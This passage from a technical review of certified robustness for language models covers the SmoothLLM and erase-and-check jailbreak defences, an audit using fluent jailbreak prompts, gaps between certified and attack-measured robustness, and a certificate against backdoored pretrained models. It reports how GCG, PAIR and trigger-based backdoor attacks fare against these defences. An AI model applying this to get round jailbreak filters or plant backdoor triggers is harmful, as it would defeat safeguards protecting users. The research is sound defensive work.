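Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability by attacking the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with GCG and PAIR on 500 harmful requests. They measured how often the attacks still worked after k character changes. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, rather than dropping to zero at a particular k.

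They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among randomly altered copies with at least k changed suffix characters, at most a share ε still produces a harmful answer. In the worst case, copies with fewer changes never stop the attack. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k changes land in the suffix),

and the binomial formula stays as it was.

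To estimate ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve to the measured success rates,

success rate after k changes ≈ a × e^(−bk) + c.

The constant c is the share of attacks that seem to survive any number of changes. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the fitted attack success rate is 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. In the paper's worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05 and wants to stop 95% of attacks. The curve falls below 0.05 at k = 5.5, so k is set to 6. If 24 characters are replaced in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, at least six replacements land in the suffix 98% of the time. The chance that a single copy stops the attack, α, is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, which by its formula would stop 99.998% of attacks. Two would already stop 99.5%, because a tie counts as a success for the defence.

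These percentages depend on how one reads ε, which is defined for a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. An average success rate of 5% could mean that each suffix works on 5% of its altered copies, or that 5% of the suffixes work on every copy and the rest on none. In the second case, the vote can't stop more than 95% of the attacks, however many copies it uses. Measuring ε separately for each suffix would show which case is closer to the truth.

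The estimate also depends on the kind of noise. When SmoothLLM replaces a run of neighbouring characters, the fitted curve for Llama 2 is 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043. This falls below 0.05 only at k = 28, but the noise changes just 24 characters in the worked example, so the method gives no guarantee there at ε = 0.05. PAIR prompts lose their effect more slowly than GCG suffixes and level off at a higher success rate, because they rely on their overall wording to persuade the chatbot, and a few typing errors don't change that much. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the curve must be refitted for every combination of model and attack. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Past measurements of ε may be too low for the suffixes that an adapting attacker would find.

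### An audit with fluent jailbreak prompts

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*) tested both defences on prompts with no adversarial suffix. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, all in ordinary, fluent text with the harmful intent spread over the whole prompt. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they would expect if that assumption failed. They predicted that jailbreaks would succeed at least as often with SmoothLLM as without a defence, and that erasing more would make no difference in erase-and-check.

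They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters replaced in each copy. Erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end, limits that averaged about 40, 118 and 198 tokens. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to classify the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts succeeded.

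| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

Erase-and-check had the same average at all three depths. Among the defences Pratap and colleagues tested on these prompts, self-denoised smoothing had the lowest average, 10.7%.

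Only two of the six models are useful for judging whether a defence helps, because the other four refused every prompt without one. On Phi-4 and Granite together, the number of successful prompts rose from 80 to 87 with SmoothLLM and fell to 63 with erase-and-check. The increase on Phi-4 alone, from 24 to 38, is the largest in the audit for this kind of prompt. Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's random typing errors weaken the model's refusals while leaving the meaning of the prompt intact. They report a p-value of about 0.03, but they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for this, so one or two results of that size could arise by chance. The audit is good evidence that SmoothLLM does little against these prompts, but the evidence that it makes a model less safe is weak.

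The results for erase-and-check are harder to interpret. A filter in front of a chatbot can block prompts but cannot make the chatbot answer one it would otherwise refuse. Yet three models that had refused everything answered between 1 and 11 prompts with the filter in place. Either the answers or the verdicts changed between runs, or the software did something other than filter the prompts. Pratap and colleagues also describe 283 of the 1,800 test records as cases in which every shortened version was unsafe, and 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' rule blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so if "unsafe" was the filter's verdict, the system should have blocked all 91. If "unsafe" described the chatbot's answers, the test did not measure erase-and-check as Kumar and colleagues define it.

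The attackers also did not adapt their attacks to either defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Nobody measured how many harmless prompts the defences would have blocked or spoiled. An automatic judge produced most of the verdicts, and Robey and colleagues had already noticed that some judges count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a successful jailbreak. This would inflate the number of jailbreaks recorded against SmoothLLM.

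The audit still shows that SmoothLLM's assumption fails for fluent prompts. A language model, like a human reader, can understand a page of text with a tenth of its characters replaced. A fluent prompt that works will therefore probably work in most of its altered copies, so α is small. At α = 0.1, the binomial formula predicts that ten copies would stop only 0.2% of attacks.

Erase-and-check assumes that the message consists of a request that the filter recognises, followed by at most d added tokens. A prompt whose intent is spread over 400 tokens has no such request at its beginning, so removing tokens from the end cannot expose one. The theorem still holds if P is the entire prompt, but it then says only that erase-and-check catches the prompt if the filter does. The fluent prompts therefore refute neither theorem, because both guarantees are limited to attacks of a particular form and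 these prompts do not have it. (Pratap and colleagues quote erase-and-check's certified rates as 92% and 99%, not 92% and 100%. Neither pair of figures says anything about prompts of this kind, since both come from the short, direct requests in AdvBench.)

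## How certified figures compare with robustness measured by attacks

The methods in the previous sections prove different things and require very different amounts of computation. In the table, a "run" means running the model once on one copy of the text.

| Method | Changes covered | Distance | Proof | Access needed | Cost per text | Largest model certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | listed synonyms at every position | none, fixed lists | deterministic | internals, special training | about 0.005 seconds | two-layer Mamba |
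| Linear bounds | moved word vectors or listed synonyms | vector distance or number of swaps | deterministic | internals | about 26 seconds for a small model | TinyBERT |
| SAFER | listed synonyms | number of swaps | statistical | answers only | 5,000 runs | BERT |
| RanMASK | any replaced words | Hamming distance | statistical | answers only | 6,000 runs | Alpaca, with the estimated factor β |
| Text-CRS | replaced, moved, inserted or deleted words | a different one for each | statistical | answers and word vectors | 100,000 runs | BERT |
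| Random deletion | replaced, inserted and deleted words | edit distance | statistical | answers only | 5,000 runs | RoBERTa |
| LipsLev | character edits, proved only for replacements | edit distance | deterministic | weights, special training | one run | small convolutional network |
| Masked detector | replaced tokens | Hamming distance | statistical | answers only | 1,000,000 runs | GPT-4o |
| Erase-and-check | up to d tokens added at the end | length of the addition | deterministic if the filter is | answers only | d + 1 runs | Llama 2 |
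| SmoothLLM | suffixes that a few character changes disable | none | statistical, with an assumption about the attack | answers only | about 10 runs | Llama 2 and Vicuna |

None of the certificates covers free paraphrase. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of "How long will I be contagious?" and "Will I be contagious for long?" Each question has six words, and turning one into the other takes four word edits. Random deletion certifies a median of two edits on news items six times as long. The certificates are even further from covering translation, a change of style throughout a text or a request spread over several messages. They also apply to labels, not to the wording of a generated answer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes the certification of large generative models as comparatively underexplored.

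### What the gap consists of

For one model, one set of test texts and one perturbation set, the gap between the measured and the certified figure has two parts:

accuracy under attack − certified accuracy = (accuracy under attack − robust accuracy) + (robust accuracy − certified accuracy).

The first bracket contains the failures that the attack missed, and the second contains the robust predictions that the proof could not confirm. Researchers can usually measure only the sum of the two.

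Loose bounds widen the gap between a model's true robustness and its certified robustness. For LipsLev's best network, certified accuracy at one edit is 23.4 points below accuracy under attack, and testing every variant showed that loose bounds account for all but 0.13 points of that difference. Casadio and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran several verification programs on the same small network and the same set of regions. CORA verified 29.10% of the regions, ERAN 57.36%, Marabou 82.24% and αβ-CROWN 88.41%. Using only CORA would therefore have underestimated the network's robustness by at least 59 points.

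Smoothing proofs are limited in a different way, because they usually use only the model's score on the noisy copies. With 10% of the tokens masked, even a perfect detector can therefore be certified against at most four changed tokens, however many copies one draws.

Using too few samples lowers the certified figure further, but more computation can fix this. For the detectors of harmful prompts, using 10,000 samples instead of a million reduced the average radius from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

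Weak attacks widen the gap between measured and actual robustness. The adversarially trained network from 2019 was 74.9% accurate under HotFlip, but only 25.8% accurate when tested on every variant. Almost two thirds of its apparent robustness came from errors that HotFlip missed.

A small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack means that we know a model's robustness precisely, not that the model is robust. Interval training narrows the gap by changing the network until the bound is nearly exact. The interval-trained CNN for film reviews has a gap of 0.8 points, but the training lowered its clean accuracy by eight points. A classifier that gives every text the same label has no gap, because no change to a text can change its prediction.

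A large gap, such as the one between 0.3% and 35.2% for the CNN trained on randomly altered reviews, can come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both. Researchers could trace LipsLev's gap to the proof and HotFlip's overestimate to the attack only because the texts had few enough variants to test them all. For longer texts, researchers can try a stronger attack and a tighter proof and see which figure changes.

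The certified figure is sometimes higher than the one measured under attack, as with SAFER on IMDB, because the two figures are for different systems and different changes to the text.

### The same attacks on certified and uncertified defences

The 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues compares eleven defences under the same rules. An attacker may consider up to 50 replacements per word and query the model up to 50 times for each word in the text. The altered text must also stay close to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector.

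The best defence overall, FreeLB++, had no certificate. It builds on FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that moves the word vectors in small steps that increase the loss and trains the model on the result. Li and colleagues removed FreeLB's limit on how far the vectors may move and used more steps. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The table gives each defence's lowest accuracy under the three attacks, because an attacker can choose the one that works best.

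| Defence | AG News: clean | AG News: lowest under attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Training on attack examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 39.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 18.0% |

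FreeLB++ leads on both datasets and has the highest clean accuracy. But it leads SAFER on IMDB by only 14 reviews in 1,000, and RanMASK did better against BERT-Attack on AG News, with 49.5% to FreeLB++'s 41.8%. All of these figures are upper limits on robustness, and FreeLB++ has no certificate to provide a lower limit.

Wang and Lin (2025) set out to extend this benchmark in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, testing seven existing defences and a new variant on six datasets, including ones for paraphrase detection and common-sense questions. None of the defences is certified. The best ones make the model less confident during training. Wang and Lin attribute part of other models' apparent robustness to extreme confidence, which leaves an attacker almost no change in the scores to follow. Majority votes hide weaknesses from attackers in a similar way.

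For their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin used TextFooler and TextBugger, which were already several years old, because the standard software library, TextAttack, contained no attack developed after 2020. A defence can therefore score well in a recent benchmark without being tested against newer attacks.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) compares certified and uncertified methods on the task of detecting machine-written text. It develops a form of adversarial training called GREATER-D and tests it against 16 kinds of alteration and attack. The table shows how often two of these succeeded. "Mixed edits" combines several kinds of edit, and A2T replaces words. EP is one of the competing defences.

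| Defence | Mixed edits succeed | A2T succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.65% | 45.47% |
| EP | 4.58% | 37.45% |
| CERT-ED | 16.74% | 6.24% |
| RanMASK | 17.00% | 11.22% |
| Text-CRS | 15.34% | 14.31% |
| GREATER-D | 8.85% | 5.09% |

The adversarially trained detector did better than all three smoothing methods in both tests. The study lists the smoothing methods under data augmentation, so these results may reflect training on noisy texts more than the vote that supports the certificates. EP is the best defence against mixed edits but hardly helps against A2T. The smoothing methods cut the success of both attacks by at least half.

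Smoothing is a reasonable defence in practice, but a larger certified radius does not predict better results under attack. Huang and colleagues explain that AdaptDel's larger radii brought no such benefit because they chose its deletion rates for the worst case the proof must consider, while real attacks search by rules of thumb that may never come near that case.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

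If an attack changes the meaning of a text, the new label may be right, although it has so far been counted as the model's error. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered texts kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling", and the classifier's switch to "negative" counted as a success for the attack.

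They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed that the meaning was the same. The minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The sentence encoder's similarity score for the two texts had to be at least 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. On IMDB, people's average rating of how well the meaning was preserved rose from 3.41 to 4.06. The share of successful attacks on BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

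For a model with 92% clean accuracy, the IMDB figures correspond to about 14% accuracy under the original attack and 79% under the strict one. This improvement comes only from a stricter definition of a fair change, with no defence added to the model. Under the strict rules, the genetic search succeeded on only slightly more single-sentence reviews than TextFooler's search (12.0% against 10.6%), although it used more than 160 times as many queries.

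A stricter definition of a synonym can invalidate a successful attack but not a certificate, because a proof that covers a large set of altered texts also covers every smaller set within it. SAFER's similarity threshold for synonyms is 0.8, lower than the one Morris and colleagues arrived at. Its certified accuracy therefore probably understates its robustness to replacements that people would accept as synonyms. Certified training may also lose some clean accuracy by teaching the model to ignore meaningful differences between words.

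Other human checks have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. *SemAttack* (2022) tested whether people still recognise the right label. On 50 Yelp reviews altered by its own attack, human accuracy was 93.9%, two points lower than on unaltered reviews. This does not contradict the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, because a reader can recognise a negative review even if some of its details have changed. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that the attacks it tested tended to succeed by reversing the original sentiment.

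Language models do not reliably produce paraphrases that keep the original label. Casadio and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase questions in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine. One annotator judged that 78% of the rephrased questions still deserved their label, and the other judged that 70% did. Across all the kinds of alteration in the study, the two often disagreed about which texts had kept their labels. A perturbation set that included free paraphrases would therefore be hard to define, even if a proof could handle it.

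### Verified regions with hardly any sentences in them

Certificates for word vectors or sentence vectors may instead cover too few real texts. To measure this coverage, Casadio and colleagues used a sentence encoder to turn each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and trained a small network to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. They drew a box around each of 3,400 such questions, extending 0.005 in both directions along every coordinate. For 88.67% of these boxes, they proved with ERAN that the network gives the right label at every point.

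The study also used 144,500 generated variants of the questions, with typing errors, repeated words and similar changes. Only 1.95% of them fell inside any of the boxes. On a second task, recognising medical questions, ERAN verified 97.86% of the boxes, but the boxes contained just 10 of 11,209 variants.

Larger boxes contain more sentences but are much harder to verify. Each small box is 0.01 wide in each of 30 dimensions, so its volume is 0.01^30, or 10^−60. Making it ten times as wide in every dimension multiplies the volume by 10^30. The wider boxes contained 38.47% of the variants of the questions about machines, but ERAN could not verify any of these boxes.

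Casadio and colleagues got better results by rotating the coordinates and fitting each box tightly around a sentence and several of its variants. Boxes built from word-level changes contained 47.67% of the test variants. Marabou verified 11.69% of these boxes for the ordinary network and 45.12% after adversarial training on them. The 47.67% figure includes unverified boxes, so the verified boxes alone may contain far fewer variants. The test was also easier because some of the same kinds of change were used to make both the boxes and the test variants.

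The proofs cover only the small network behind the encoder. If the encoder places a sentence with a different meaning inside a verified box, the network is guaranteed to label it wrongly, even though the proof is correct. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. For example, when asked to rephrase a question about whether the user is talking to a human, Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has a different meaning. The network would mislabel this sentence if its vector fell inside the box. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting three figures together: the share of boxes verified, the share of unseen variants inside the boxes, and the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. The earlier radii for transformers were reported with only the equivalent of the first figure.

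### The case against treating certificates as security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. Their central point is that an attacked text can also earn a certificate, but this matters less when the attacker can make only a limited number of changes, as the first section explained. They also argue that only the absence of a certificate gives an operator reliable information. This is hard to defend for text, because a missing certificate often results from the method rather than the text. LipsLev, for example, failed to certify many texts on which its best network was correct under every single-character edit.

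Certificates may also help attackers. Someone who knows that a text has a radius of two words can skip changes of one or two words and start with three. This saves very little, because each additional word edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million. Knowing the radii of many texts would be more useful, since an attacker could pick the texts with the smallest radii. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, which would be easy for most operators. The guarantee inside the radius holds even if the attacker knows the radius.

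A more serious objection is that the distance used in a certificate may not match the changes that matter. Suppose a certificate covers every change to an image whose Euclidean length is at most 1, and the image has 10,000 pixel values. An attacker who changes every value by only 0.01 reaches that limit, because √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. So if the operator is worried about the largest change to any one value, the certified radius is only 0.01. The mismatch is worse for text, where inserting a single word can count as almost 200 substitutions. The best reply is to choose a distance that fits what the attacker can do, and edit-distance certificates were a direct response to this problem. Cullen and colleagues themselves mention edit distance as a promising direction. Edit distance doesn't help with paraphrase, for which nobody has a suitable distance.

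They also fear that words such as "guarantee" will make users neglect other protection. They consider the reply that an incomplete improvement is still an improvement, but expect the result to be "security theatre", which looks like protection but provides little. The paper supports this claim about user behaviour with an analogy to data privacy, not a study of people who use certified systems. Attack results can mislead users just as easily, as the 74.9% under HotFlip did, but a certificate at least has a stated limit that an operator can print next to the result.

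Their criticism of the software and of the way researchers compare methods is the hardest to answer. They want open, carefully checked code, and comparisons of how much computation every type of certificate needs. The main competition for verification programs covers only methods related to interval bounds. Several cases in the earlier sections support their criticism, including RanMASK's radii, which appear to be one word too high, and the jailbreak defence that reported 28 certified tokens when the correct formula allows six. Certificates do have the advantage that such errors can be found by checking the formulas, while exposing an inflated attack result requires inventing a better attack.

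### When the attacker alters the training

All the certificates so far assume that the attacker changes only the text. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the model gives the label the attacker wants when a text contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and behaves normally otherwise. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned pretrained model, which a user then downloads and trains further for a particular task.

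An ordinary certificate compares one model's answers to two texts, x and x′. He and colleagues want to guarantee

f(x′; θ′) = f(x; θ),

where θ′ are the parameters that the user ends up with and θ those that would have resulted from clean pretraining. The defender can run the model with θ′ as often as necessary, but the model with θ does not exist.

The method adds random noise to the parameters of the layers nearest the output, both during the user's training and afterwards, when it makes 20 noisy copies of the model. For each incoming text, it searches for the passages where small changes affect the model's output most, because these may contain the trigger. It then randomises those passages more heavily than the rest and takes a majority vote.

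If w is the probability of randomising each token of the trigger, a trigger of n tokens is completely randomised with probability w^n. The prediction is certified if

lower bound on the top label's score − (1 − w^n) > 0.5.

Twenty unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.861 at 95% confidence. For a trigger of five tokens, w must then exceed 0.91. RanMASK would have to hide over 90% of the text to reach that, while He and colleagues can leave most of it readable.

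This advantage depends on the search finding the trigger. The theorem assumes that the trigger lies inside the passages the search marked, and if it doesn't, the actual w is much lower. The theorem also assumes that the smoothed model agrees with the clean model on every text without a trigger. He and colleagues argue that this holds approximately if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is small enough. But small steps keep the parameters close to the poisoned ones the user downloaded. The assumption is still plausible, since backdoored models normally behave well on ordinary texts, but the defender has no clean model to check it against.

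On SST-2 with BERT, the average certified radius was 34.87% of a text's tokens, compared with 27.51% for TextGuard, an earlier certified defence. The strongest of three backdoor attacks still succeeded 45.12% of the time, compared with 52.62% with TextGuard. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the largest model tested, it succeeded 26.82% of the time. Large average radii and frequent successful attacks can occur together if the attacks succeed mainly on texts with small radii. Otherwise, one of the assumptions must be failing. Comparing each text's radius with the result of the attack on it would show which explanation is right.

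Part of the protection needs neither assumption, because the proofs for masking and random deletion hold for any base classifier, including a poisoned one. If random deletion certifies a text for three edits, inserting a trigger of up to three words cannot change the smoothed classifier's label. However, the certificate does not guarantee that a cleanly trained model would have given the same label.
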